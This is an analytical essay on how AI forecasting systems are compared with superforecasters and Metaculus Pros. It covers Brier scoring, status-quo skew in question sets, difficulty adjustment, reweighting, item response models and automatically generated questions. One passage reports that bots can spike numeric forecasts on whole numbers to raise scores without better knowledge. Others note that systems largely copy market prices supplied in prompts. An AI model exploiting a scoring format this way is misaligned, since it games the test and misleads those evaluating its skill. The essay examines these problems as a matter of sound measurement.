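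The evidence is weak partly because the samples are small. Wilson warns against putting much weight on these splits, and the order of the formats wasn't stable, since the bots did least badly on binary questions in Q2 2025. If the spring averages were exact, a set with about 58% binary and 42% numeric questions would have ended in a tie, so a modest change in the mix could have reversed the result. Luck on a handful of numeric questions could also have reversed it.

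Numeric questions may also favour bots for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill. Forecasters answer these questions with a probability distribution. When the outcome must be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, a bot can submit a distribution with spikes on the whole numbers and nothing between them. This raises its score even if it knows no more about Airbus than other forecasters do. People can't easily do the same because they have to draw their distributions on a screen. Metaculus converts such questions to a different format when it discovers the problem.

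In the spring results, the Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. This pattern would appear if the Pros leaned further towards the status quo than the bots did. For example, if the Pros give an event 5% and the bots give it 10%, the Pros win by 5 points when it doesn't happen and the bots win by 69 when it does. The Pros then come out ahead on average only if such events happen less than about 7% of the time. The published averages don't show whether the Pros leaned this way, and the bots' strength on numeric questions could also explain some of the large wins.

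### The Metaculus Cup

An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The bot's win in the summer Cup is impressive, but it is an imprecise measure of skill because each Cup has only a few dozen questions, so a handful of results can move a competitor several places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that a bot called laertes led on 20 August with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588. When the contest ended 16 days later, bots held first and second place. The AI company Preseen, with which de Neufville works, came third in the spring Cup but finished outside the top five in summer.

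Cup rankings also depend on how many questions each competitor answers, because points add up over the contest. In summer 2025, one of Metaculus's own bots, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 37th of 551 entrants. It also ranked 37th among the 51 entrants who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom third of that group.

### Why the parity dates differ

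In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended ForecastBench's trend in a straight line and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) expected AI to pass its community by April 2026 and its Pro forecasters by mid-2027.

The mix of questions can cause this kind of disagreement, because the same system can catch up with people at different times on different mixes. Suppose an AI system leads people by 0.005 Brier points on dataset questions, trails them by 0.02 on market questions, and improves by 0.01 a year on both. It is already ahead in a contest with only dataset questions. On an even mix, it trails by 0.0075 and would catch up in nine months. On market questions alone, it would take two years.

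On ForecastBench, however, the two types reached parity only about two months apart, in May and July. The mix of questions is probably a smaller part of the disagreement with Metaculus than the other differences between the contests:

| | ForecastBench tournament board | FutureEval model leaderboard | Metaculus Pro–bot comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Binary, half from data series and half from markets | Binary, numeric and multiple choice | Binary, numeric and multiple choice |
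| AI forecasters | Any system a developer submits | Major models with one fixed prompt | Ten of the best bots |
| News | Developers may supply it | One search before forecasting | Developers choose |
| Combining forecasts | Developers may combine models | Five runs of the same model | Median of ten bots on binary questions |
| Human benchmark | Superforecasters in July 2024 | Metaculus community and Pros | Ten Pros, with new forecasts each season |

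Metaculus's mid-2027 date applies to the FutureEval model leaderboard, where models get little help. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that, as of May 2026, the best model on that leaderboard, Gemini 3.1, was approaching the community's level but was still far behind the Pros. By then, specialised bots in Metaculus's spring tournament had nearly matched the Pros. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialised systems. A date for "AI" therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of system.

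News access could also distort comparisons within ForecastBench. The Institute runs its own baseline models without news, so they have no information about events after their training data ended. Such a model may do better on questions about slow-moving quantities than on current events for reasons that have little to do with judgment. On Metaculus, the Pros had three days for each question, while the bots had only the last hour and a half of that period and had access to slightly later news.

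### Short horizons

ForecastBench asks for dataset forecasts at horizons of up to ten years, but its newest rankings are based mostly on the shortest horizons. The Institute adds a system to the preliminary board once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, typically about ten days after the system submits its forecasts. The shortest horizon is seven days and the next is 30, so a ranking made at ten days reflects only the seven-day forecasts. A system can join the main leaderboard only after 50 days, when its 30-day forecasts have also resolved but its 90-day forecasts have not.

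This matters for the 17 systems that ranked above superforecasters in July. By then, the superforecasters' dataset score included forecasts made up to a year ahead. ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment should account for distant outcomes being harder to predict. But it can't show whether a system that is good at seven-day forecasts is also good at one-year forecasts, because the new systems' one-year forecasts haven't resolved.

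People's forecasting skill depends heavily on the horizon. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Short contests will overstate how well AI systems compare with people if the systems' skill fades faster than people's as the horizon lengthens, and understate it if their skill fades more slowly.

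The Metaculus results don't settle this either. The spring tournament ran from January to mid-April and used questions that resolved by May, so no forecast extended much more than four months ahead. Neither Wilson's spring analysis nor the Institute's July announcement breaks down results by forecast horizon.

### Interest rates as a test case

Neither publication gives scores by topic, although both question sets cover many subjects. Good Judgment describes one comparison on a single topic, a Financial Times test of an AI system's forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The newspaper ran the AI on past decisions while trying to keep later information from it. The AI did about as well as the market, partly because it relied on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

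Its main example is September 2025, when the Fed cut rates after nine months without a change. The superforecasters held at 100% for a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI slipped below 90% before catching up. The superforecasters correctly predicted a change, so they didn't win here by favoring the status quo. But their advantage was small, because a 90% forecast had a Brier score of 0.01, compared with zero for theirs. The test also covers little more than a dozen decisions, so it can't show much about forecasting in general.

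Good Judgment's other example shows how hard it can be to identify the status quo. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, traders swung towards the view that the Fed would stop raising rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. The status quo could be defined as an unchanged rate or as another increase after a series of them. A forecaster who always predicted the status quo would do badly under the first definition and well under the second. Anyone who splits results by status quo would have to choose a definition before looking at the outcome.

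### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year before November 2026. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the concept. People at the Institute told the blog that AI systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions. They expected gradual improvement and were working on a new benchmark.

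Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that Cassi is confident in its system's conditional forecasts and already provides them to paying institutions. Without published scores, this does not show that the forecasts are accurate.

Conditional questions are slow to test because organisers can score them only when the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, 1,000 questions will yield about 100 scores. Every scored question will be one whose unlikely condition came true. The test is still fair, because forecasters know from the start that their answers count only in that case, and the condition is a separate event from the one they are forecasting.

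### Sorting by what happened

Poor scores on questions where the status quo changed don't show that AI forecasters merely expect the status quo, or that their good overall scores come from questions where it held. Any sensible forecaster will score badly on unlikely events that happen, and one who expects upheaval everywhere will score well on them.

Suppose 100 events each have a 10% chance, and ten of them happen. Four constant forecasters would get these Brier scores:

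| Forecast on every question | 10 questions where the event happened | 90 questions where it didn't | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The forecaster who says 10% gives the correct probability for every question and has the best overall score. But the forecaster who always says 100% scores best on the events that happened, and the one who always says 0% scores best on those that didn't. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only if both outcomes can occur within the group being scored. If an analyst scores only the questions where something changed, forecasters do better by exaggerating the chance of change.

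Striking anecdotes have the same problem. Good Judgment chose the Fed's September 2025 rate cut as an example after it had happened, and a list of confident forecasts that came true would make even an always overconfident forecaster look good. A score covering every Fed decision in the period would be much better evidence.

Sorting questions by forecasters' average error can hide the same mistake. If almost everyone gives an event a 10% chance, the average error will be small if it doesn't happen and large if it does. A group of "hard" questions chosen this way will therefore contain many surprises, and forecasters who lean towards unlikely outcomes will do well on it.

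Ranking forecasters only on events that happened, or only on events that didn't, is a mistake, but looking at both groups together is legitimate. Finley's tornado table covers both, showing the tornadoes he missed alongside his false alarms. An AI system that gave an average of 40% to events that happened and 5% to events that didn't would be distinguishing between them, whereas a no-change forecaster would give both groups the same low probability.

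A fairer test would sort questions by how likely change seemed before anyone knew the outcome. The organisers could judge this by the market price on the day forecasts were due, or by how often similar events had happened. Within a group of questions priced at 5% to 15%, honest forecasts would still earn the best expected score. A forecaster who always said 0% would score worse than one who could tell the more likely changes from the less likely ones.

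Neither the Institute's July results nor Wilson's spring analysis sorts questions this way. Doing so for rare changes would take far more questions than one tournament provides. If each question has a 5% chance of change, a group needs about 2,000 questions to contain 100 changes, almost seven times the 297 that Metaculus scored in spring 2026.

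## Adjusting for difficulty and changing the weights

A contest can correct for its mix of questions by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty from the scores on it, or by changing how much each kind of question counts. ForecastBench does both. The difficulty adjustment is useful when forecasters have answered different questions, but when everyone has answered the same ones, only changing the weights can alter the ranking.

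### How ForecastBench estimates difficulty

ForecastBench originally ranked entries by their plain Brier scores. This worked while everyone answered the same questions, but Bastani and colleagues explain that it stopped working once new models joined in later rounds. The benchmark now subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty from each score before averaging.

For dataset questions, the estimate comes from a statistical model called two-way fixed effects:

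Brier score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

The forecaster effect is how much better or worse than average a forecaster does on any question. The question effect is how badly forecasters in general do on a given question. Software finds the values of both effects that together best fit all the scores, and the benchmark subtracts the question effects from those scores. For market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due.

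Suppose A and B face three dataset questions, all of which resolve No, and only the second question has a forecast from both.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's forecast | 30% | 40% | – | |
| B's forecast | – | 20% | 60% | |
| A's Brier score | 0.09 | 0.16 | – | 0.125 |
| B's Brier score | – | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Question effect | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.42 | |
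| A's adjusted score | +0.06 | +0.06 | – | +0.06 |
| B's adjusted score | – | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

A has the better plain average, but B did better by 0.12 on the question they shared. Under the model, that 0.12 is the difference in skill and the rest of the difference in their scores comes from the questions, so B ranks above A.

If these had been market questions priced at 10%, 30% and 50%, the price's squared errors would have been 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25. Subtracting these from the forecasters' squared errors on the same questions gives A an average of +0.075 and B an average of +0.03. B still leads, but by 0.045 instead of 0.12. A and B don't need to have answered any of the same questions, because each is compared with the price.

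The first method is fragile when few questions overlap. In the example, if Question 2 had resolved Yes, A would have beaten B on it by 0.28 and led after adjustment. The real benchmark has far more scores, but it also relies on shared questions.

An ideal adjustment would remove only the part of the score that no forecaster can avoid. The statistician David Aldous shows that the expected squared error on a question is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the true chance and q is the forecast. The first term is the same for everyone, but nobody knows p.

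Subtracting the price's actual error also removes some of the luck from a forecaster's score. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, the market prices it at 10%, and a forecaster says 12%. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.774 if the event happens and 0.014 if it doesn't, a difference of 0.76. After subtracting the price's error, the two scores are −0.036 and +0.004, only 0.04 apart. Subtraction also keeps the Brier score proper because forecasters can't influence the number subtracted, whereas dividing each question's score by a reference score makes it improper, as described earlier.

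The Forecasting Research Institute tested the adjustment in a simulation, where the true skill of each forecaster is known. Dominus, the pseudonymous writer of the forum analysis mentioned earlier, gives these results from the Institute's methodology paper:

| Measure | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Absolute Brier skill score (a variant of the skill score) | 0.78 |
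| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the measure ranked the forecasters exactly by skill, and 0 means that its ranking was unrelated to skill. The simulation included question sets on which the market and the forecasters disagreed more than usual about which questions were hard. The simulation supports using the adjustment rather than the plain Brier score, but only to the extent that real forecasters resemble the simulated ones.

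Nobody knows the true ranking on the live benchmark, so the Institute measured how stable the rankings were. After 50 days, the correlation for market questions had levelled off at about 0.8 to 0.9, and around 70% of the entries in the top quarter stayed there. New models therefore join the main leaderboard only after 50 days.

### Comparing forecasters from different years

GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters have no questions in common, so on dataset questions the benchmark can compare them only through other models. If the superforecasters beat a model by 0.02 in 2024 and GPT-4.5 beats the same model by 0.01 in 2025, the adjustment puts the superforecasters 0.01 ahead of GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that less overlap makes the ranking less certain.

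The comparison works only if the linking model is equally skilled in both years. A model without access to news knows less about current events as time passes, so its forecasts may get worse. The adjustment would then count some of that decline as extra difficulty in the later questions, and so overrate newer systems that answered only those questions. ForecastBench limits this problem by excluding models from the difficulty estimates more than a year after their training data ends, though their forecasts could still get worse within that year.

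On market questions, the adjustment uses the market price to compare difficulty between the two years, which assumes that markets were equally accurate in both. The price had a Brier score of 0.100 on the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions, compared with an average of 0.077 across the whole benchmark. The adjustment treats this entire difference as difficulty. If markets were also less efficient in 2024, they were easier to beat, and the adjustment overstates the superforecasters' skill.

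Li and colleagues avoid both assumptions in their Polymarket study by comparing each pair of models only on questions that both answered. They report the average difference in Brier scores for each pair, with a confidence interval. This is the safest comparison, but it can't rank two forecasters who never answered the same question.

### When everyone answers the same questions

If all the forecasters answer the same questions, the adjustment subtracts the same total from each of them:

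average adjusted score = average Brier score − average difficulty

The forecasters' order and the gaps between them stay the same whether the difficulty estimates are good or bad, and whether they come from a market price or a statistical model.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) proves this for market prices and confirms it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench data. The preprint names no individual authors, has not been peer reviewed, and comes from a group that builds forecasting systems. This matters little for the proof, which is a few lines of algebra, or for the confirmation, which uses public data, but it matters more for the statistical estimates discussed below.

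In the preprint's rankings for the July 2024 round, the 130 AI entries came in the same order whether they were ranked by Brier score or by how far they beat or trailed the market price. The price scored 0.069, better than all 130. The leading entry, a version of GPT-4o, scored 0.100, and 14 of the top 15 entries had the price in their prompts. Subtracting the price's score from every entry's score therefore doesn't lower the rank of entries that copy the price.

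The adjustment does change the order when forecasters choose different questions. The preprint also ranked 23 individual superforecasters, who had each answered between 20 and 56 of the same 56 market questions. These are four of them:

| Forecaster | Questions answered | Rank by Brier score | Rank by margin over the price | Rank after two-way adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F01 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
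| F09 | 25 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| F15 | 30 | 15 | 1 | 6 |
| F17 | 29 | 17 | 2 | 4 |

F15 and F17 look mediocre on the plain Brier score but good on both adjusted measures, so they probably answered harder questions than most. But the two adjustments don't agree closely, and with so few questions per person, none of the exact ranks is reliable.

Changing the scoring scale can't change how entries rank, but it can change forecasts of when one will overtake another. When Kučinskas and colleagues switched the leaderboard from the Brier score to the Brier Index, every entry kept its rank. But the projected date for AI to catch up with superforecasters, based on a straight-line trend, moved from March to May 2027, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.

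### The score for copying the price

On ForecastBench's market questions, an adjusted score of zero means that a forecaster did exactly as well as the market price. In August 2026, Dominus used this to calculate what an entry would score by only copying the price.

Forecasters see the market price from ten days before the due date, while the benchmark measures difficulty with the price on the due date. Across 3,175 resolved questions, the newer price scored 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, so a forecaster who copies the older price scores about 0.0076 worse than the newer price. To turn adjusted scores into an Index, the benchmark adds back the average difficulty of its market questions, which was 0.0769 on 11 August.

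| Forecaster | Adjusted market score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Price on the due date | 0 | 72.26 |
| Price shown to forecasters | +0.0076 | 70.93 |

For the superforecasters, 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) gives the published Index of 75.6. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than 70.93, so about three quarters would have done at least as well by copying the price in the prompt.

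The copying score is a far better reference point than the 50 earned by always forecasting 50%, but it changes over time. In April 2026, the price on the due date had an Index of 76.31 and the superforecasters had 80.3. Both later fell by more than four points, although the superforecasters' forecasts and their adjusted score of −0.0173 hadn't changed. They fell because the average difficulty of the benchmark's market questions had risen by 37%, which lowered the whole scale. Comparing one entry's April score with another's August score would therefore be a serious mistake.

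Dominus also tested whether each entry's gap from the price could be due to luck. The data included 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions, and 527 entries had enough forecasts to test. For each entry, Dominus randomly resampled its questions 2,000 times and recalculated its average each time. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

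The count of 442 probably overstates how many entries did worse than they would have by copying the price they were shown. Dominus describes the count as a comparison with that price, but the adjusted scores use the newer price, which is harder to beat. The 527 entries also appear to include models that had no price in their prompts, since the leaderboard has only 273 entries.

The finding that no entry beat the price is also weaker than it sounds. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false positives among the accepted results, and appears from the published results to have applied it separately to entries above and below the price. If only one of 527 entries stood out above the price, it would need a p-value of about 0.0001 to pass. With 2,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0005, so at least six entries would have had to beat the price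 convincingly for any of them to pass. The result therefore rules out a large group of clear winners, but not one or two.

Without the correction, the two best entries pass, with p-values of 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Luck alone could explain two such results, since the true gap might have been zero for about 90 entries. Dominus replies that other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. This is a good defence of the superforecasters' result, because the Institute chose them as its benchmark in 2024, before any of their questions had resolved. It is weaker for Cassi's result, because the Institute singled out that system for its high score on largely the same market questions.

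Some evidence supports Good Judgment's suspicion that the top systems rely on market prices. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a percentage point of it. Dominus found that 67% of the forecasts from red-lizard, an anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, were within half a point of the price. Closeness doesn't prove copying, because when the market price is 1%, a forecaster who has never seen it may also say 1%. The superforecasters saw the prices as well, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

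The Vaticinus preprint instead measures whether a forecast adds information to the market price. It predicts outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and the forecast together, and measures how much the average log score improves. AI models improved it by about 0.001 and individual superforecasters by about 0.09. On the same 56 questions, the gap between the two groups was 0.087, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.177. This suggests that the superforecasters knew something the market didn't, but the interval nearly includes zero and there was only one round of human forecasts.

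The superforecasters may also have benefited from newer prices. On these questions, the preprint reports a Brier score of 0.087 for the superforecaster median and 0.131 for the market price, apparently the older one. Dominus reports 0.100 for the newer price on nearly the same questions. If both market scores are right, anyone could have achieved about 70% of the superforecasters' improvement over the older price by checking the market again before answering, which models without web access couldn't do.

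### What equal weights do

To reweight a score, organisers sort the questions into strata, average the scores within each one, and decide how much each average should count:

reweighted score = sum over strata of (target share × mean score)

The target shares must add up to 1. ForecastBench has two strata, market and dataset questions, and gives each a share of one half. Without fixed shares, dataset questions would dominate, because each requires up to eight forecasts, while a market question requires only one.

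The choice of weights can determine whether a forecaster gains by copying the market price. Karger and colleagues' original leaderboard used 422 dataset forecasts and 76 market questions for the human comparison. The Imputed Forecaster, which copied the crowd on market questions, scored 0.162 overall when the two kinds of question had equal weight, so it would beat an entry that scored 0.17 on both. If every forecast had counted equally, it would have scored 0.223 and lost to that entry.

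The preliminary leaderboard goes further and gives market questions no weight. Good Judgment compared relying on this leaderboard to grading a student on the multiple-choice section and skipping the essays.

Equal shares also make the overall score less precise. By August 2026, the superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset forecasts, so one market question counted as much as nine dataset forecasts. If scores vary equally on both kinds and are independent, the sampling variance of the overall score is

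¼ × (σ²/57 + σ²/521)

where σ² is the variance of a single score. The market questions account for 90% of the total. The overall score is about as precise as a simple average of 206 questions, although it draws on 578 forecasts. Even this is optimistic, because the 521 dataset forecasts cover at most 110 questions at several horizons, and results for the same question at different horizons tend to be related.

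FutureSearch's tests give a sense of how many questions a reliable comparison needs. The clearest lead was 0.010 Brier points, with a margin of error of about 0.003 on 1,810 shared questions. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so with 57 questions the margin would be about 0.017. Dominus found almost exactly that margin of error for the superforecasters' lead over the market price. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions was less than 0.005, so it could have reversed if a few questions had resolved differently.

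Giving dataset questions more weight would reduce this error, but it would also make the contest more about extrapolating data series. The best solution is to resolve more market questions that have human forecasts.

### Reweighting by market certainty

The difficulty adjustment assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone. If one forecaster is better on quiet questions and another on change-prone ones, as in the earlier example where they tied at a two-to-one mix, the mix still determines who leads after the adjustment.

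Dominus looked for this problem by sorting the 423,396 forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%. The average entry did best relative to the price when the market was least certain. Its score relative to the price differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain groups, twice the superforecasters' lead over the price. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tested AI forecasters against market prices, found the same pattern. Its models were most competitive when the price was within 10 percentage points of 50% and least competitive when it was below 10% or above 90%.

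This pattern makes sense because there is little to gain on a nearly settled question. If the price is 2% and the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who says 0% beats the price by only 0.0004 in Brier score, while one who says 20% loses to it by about 0.04. A set full of such questions therefore makes the average AI system look worse relative to the market, even though the system's own Brier score looks excellent.

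Dominus also found that when the market's squared error rose by a given amount, the average entry's rose by only about two thirds as much. This is weak evidence of skill on hard questions, because a forecaster who always says 50% has an error of 0.25 whatever happens and would seem to do especially well whenever the market was badly wrong. Sorting questions by market price is a better test because it uses only information available before the outcome.

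The superforecasters' market questions included fewer near-certain prices and more mid-range ones than the benchmark's usual mix. To estimate how much this mattered, Dominus used the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the price. Their results varied much less with market certainty, by 0.013 between the extreme groups instead of 0.035. Correcting for the mix moved the superforecasters' adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly increasing their lead over the price. The change is tiny compared with the 95% confidence interval of −0.0354 to −0.0016.

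The mix of prices therefore doesn't explain why the superforecasters did better than the market. But Dominus estimated the correction from how other strong entries did at each level of certainty, because 57 questions are too few to show reliably where the superforecasters did best. The analysis also groups prices near 0% with those near 100% and doesn't identify which outcome was the status quo. It doesn't show how the superforecasters and the best AI systems would rank on questions where change was a serious possibility.

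### Weights for related questions

Metaculus has used weights for another reason, which is to stop related questions from counting as independent evidence. In its 2024 bot tournament, Metaculus proposed giving each question in a group of N logically related ones a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

A question that stands alone gets a weight of 1. Each question in a group of three gets 0.5, so the group counts as 1.5 questions. A group of 64, such as one question for each team in a basketball championship, counts as about six. When the organisers ask the same question again, the second version gets a weight of one half, the third one third, and so on.

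These weights greatly changed some bots' ranks on a provisional leaderboard from September 2024. One of Metaculus's own bots rose from 13th to 6th, partly because it had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms that together now counted as 1.5 questions. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, although it had forecast on more than 100 questions. Metaculus attributes such large changes to statistical noise and expects the weighted and unweighted rankings to converge as the number of questions grows.

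A single question could matter just as much. Another Metaculus bot ranked 40th among the bots but first when Metaculus compared each bot with the Pro Forecasters. One reason was a question about whether "Rockstar" would win a music award. The bot gave it 1%, the typical bot gave it 62%, and the answer was Yes, so the bot lost 383 points. The Pros hadn't answered that question, so it didn't count in the comparison with them.

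Weighting for relatedness doesn't correct a lean towards the status quo, and it can make it worse. If a group has one question for each of seven candidates, the weights reduce the group's influence, but six of its seven answers are still No. If Metaculus asks every week whether a ceasefire will collapse, and the ceasefire collapses in the tenth week, the only Yes makes up 10% of the series without weights. With weights of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on down to 1/10, it makes up 3.4%, so a forecaster who always said No would lose less for missing the collapse.

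### Item response models

Schools have long faced the problem of comparing students who took different tests. Item response models address it by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how well it separates strong from weak performers. For a question with b = 0 and a = 2.3, a person with ability 1 has a 91% chance of answering correctly and a person with ability −1 has a 9% chance. If a is only 0.3, their chances are 57% and 43%, so the answer reveals much less about them.

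A two-way fixed-effects model also estimates forecaster skill and question difficulty together, but only the discrimination term gives some questions more weight than others. The discrimination term can therefore change how forecasters rank even when they all answer the same questions.

Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, applied a version of this to 241 people from the Good Judgment Project who had answered nearly all of 133 questions. The model's ability estimates had a rank correlation of only −0.43 with average Brier scores. Lower Brier scores are better, so identical rankings would have given −1. The model therefore changed the order considerably.

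The new ranking isn't clearly better. The person with the highest estimated ability made many forecasts of 0% or 100%, and the model only lightly penalized the wrong ones. The person with the best Brier score was more cautious. Merkle and colleagues find the model's treatment of bold forecasts appealing, but on a question set in which few of the events happen, the model could reward someone who rounds every unlikely event down to zero.

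They also tested how closely estimates from ten of a person's forecasts matched estimates from that person's other forecasts. The average correlation was 0.73 for the model, 0.59 for Brier scores standardized within each question, and 0.48 for plain Brier scores. The model's estimates were the most consistent, but this test compares each measure only with itself. A measure could be consistent because it reflects a habit of making extreme forecasts rather than skill.

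In *An IRT forecasting model*, Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) tied their version directly to the Brier score, weighting each question's score in proportion to the question's discrimination. In simulations, the model's estimates of ability correlated with true ability at 0.97 when the data were complete and at least 0.85 when 80% of the forecasts were missing.

Bo and colleagues also classified 157 questions by whether the status quo had held. It held on 120, changed on 32, and was unclear on five. The model poorly fitted 13 of the 32 questions where the status quo changed and seven of the 120 where it held. The poorly fitted questions had an average discrimination of 0.3, compared with 2.3 overall, so they had little effect on the ability estimates.

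If nobody could have foreseen these changes, reducing their weight removes noise, which is how Bo and colleagues interpret it. But a forecaster who foresaw several of them would get little credit, because most people who were good at the other questions had missed them. The model also estimates the weights after the outcomes are known. Giving many of the changes less weight increases the influence of the status-quo questions, the opposite of what critics of question sets with few changes want.

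Estimating forecasters' ability with an item response model brought only a small practical gain. Bo and colleagues used three years of forecasts to predict 130 people's Brier scores in the fourth year. The ability estimates accounted for 39% of the variation, and the earlier Brier scores for 37%. According to Vaticinus Research, the AI forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena also uses an item response model and gives less weight to questions that the market has nearly settled.

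Adjustments and weights have clearly changed the rankings of individual superforecasters who answered different questions, bots on Metaculus and members of the Good Judgment Project. They have not been shown to reverse the order of superforecasters and the best AI systems on a common set of questions. None of these analyses gave extra weight to questions on which change had seemed likely in advance. Doing so would be the most direct test of whether a question set in which little changes favours weaker forecasters.

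## Question sets built to reduce the skew

Organisers can change which questions they ask instead of adjusting scores afterwards. They have tried writing harder questions, pairing each Yes with a No, keeping only questions that looked uncertain beforehand, and dropping the yes/no format. Some of these changes lower the score of a forecaster who always predicts no change, but don't make the set a better test of judgement.

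### A generator that aims for uncertainty

FutureSearch built a system in which AI agents write, check and later resolve forecasting questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used it to produce 1,499 yes/no questions about the last months of 2025.

The system started with 2,500 texts. Most were news articles, and 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts for large US companies. One agent read each text, searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions. Another turned each of these into a full question with definitions, a deadline and a source for the answer, which produced 14,073 candidates. Other agents then graded each candidate on quality, clarity and whether an agent could find the answer. Only questions with the top grade on all three passed, and about 11% of the candidates remained after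 FutureSearch removed duplicates.

FutureSearch screened for difficulty mainly through its instructions to the agents. It told them to write questions on which a reasonable forecast would be between 5% and 95%, ideally between 30% and 70%, and on which two good forecasters could differ by 20 percentage points. The agents were to set any numeric threshold where the answer was most uncertain. They were also to avoid questions on which nobody could do much better than the base rate, such as whether a large earthquake would happen by December. Another agent then forecast each question. FutureSearch planned to drop questions that this agent put below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few.

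Despite this screening, only 436 questions (29.1%) resolved Yes, while 1,058 resolved No and the system annulled five. Bosse and colleagues put the Yes share of Metaculus's binary questions at about 30%, so the split was no more even than the one human question writers produce. About half the questions would have resolved Yes if their chances had been centred on 50%, as the agents' ideal range required. The agents probably overestimated how likely change was. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* reports that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No, because governments and the EU work slowly. An AI screener can remove questions that look settled, but it will miss any that it misjudges as uncertain.

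The set still separated the models clearly. The last column below compares each score with that of a constant forecaster at the base rate.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill relative to the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 28% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 13% |
| Always 29% | 0.207 | 0% |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | −21% |
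| Always 0% | 0.292 | −41% |

Bosse and colleagues resampled the questions 10,000 times. Gemini 3 Pro came first every time, and GPT-5 came second in 99.1% of the samples. The models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, well above the base rate, so they didn't get these scores by leaning towards No. A large set in which most questions are hard to predict can therefore give a stable ranking even if 71% of them resolve No.

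### Errors in automatic resolution

Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie on the 131 questions where they disagreed. An expert checked 100 answers and found four errors: a Yes that should have been No, a No that should have been Yes, and two questions that the system should have annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that about 4% of the questions needed annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

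Gemini 3 Pro resolved most of the questions and also won the contest. If it misreads a question the same way when forecasting and when resolving, it gains an unfair advantage, but that advantage is probably too small to explain its lead. If 2% of the answers were reversed, its forecasts on those questions would have to be, on average, about 38 percentage points closer to the wrong answer than GPT-5's to account for its 0.015 lead over GPT-5.

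Resolution errors would matter more for status-quo bias if most of them went in the same direction. To resolve a question No, an agent often has to establish that something didn't happen, and for obscure events a lack of news reports proves little. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents resolved it incorrectly because they relied on search results instead of checking the list. An agent that resolves a question No whenever it finds no evidence of the event will reward forecasters who never expect change. The expert's sample had one wrong answer in each direction, which is too few to show whether the system errs more often toward Yes or No.

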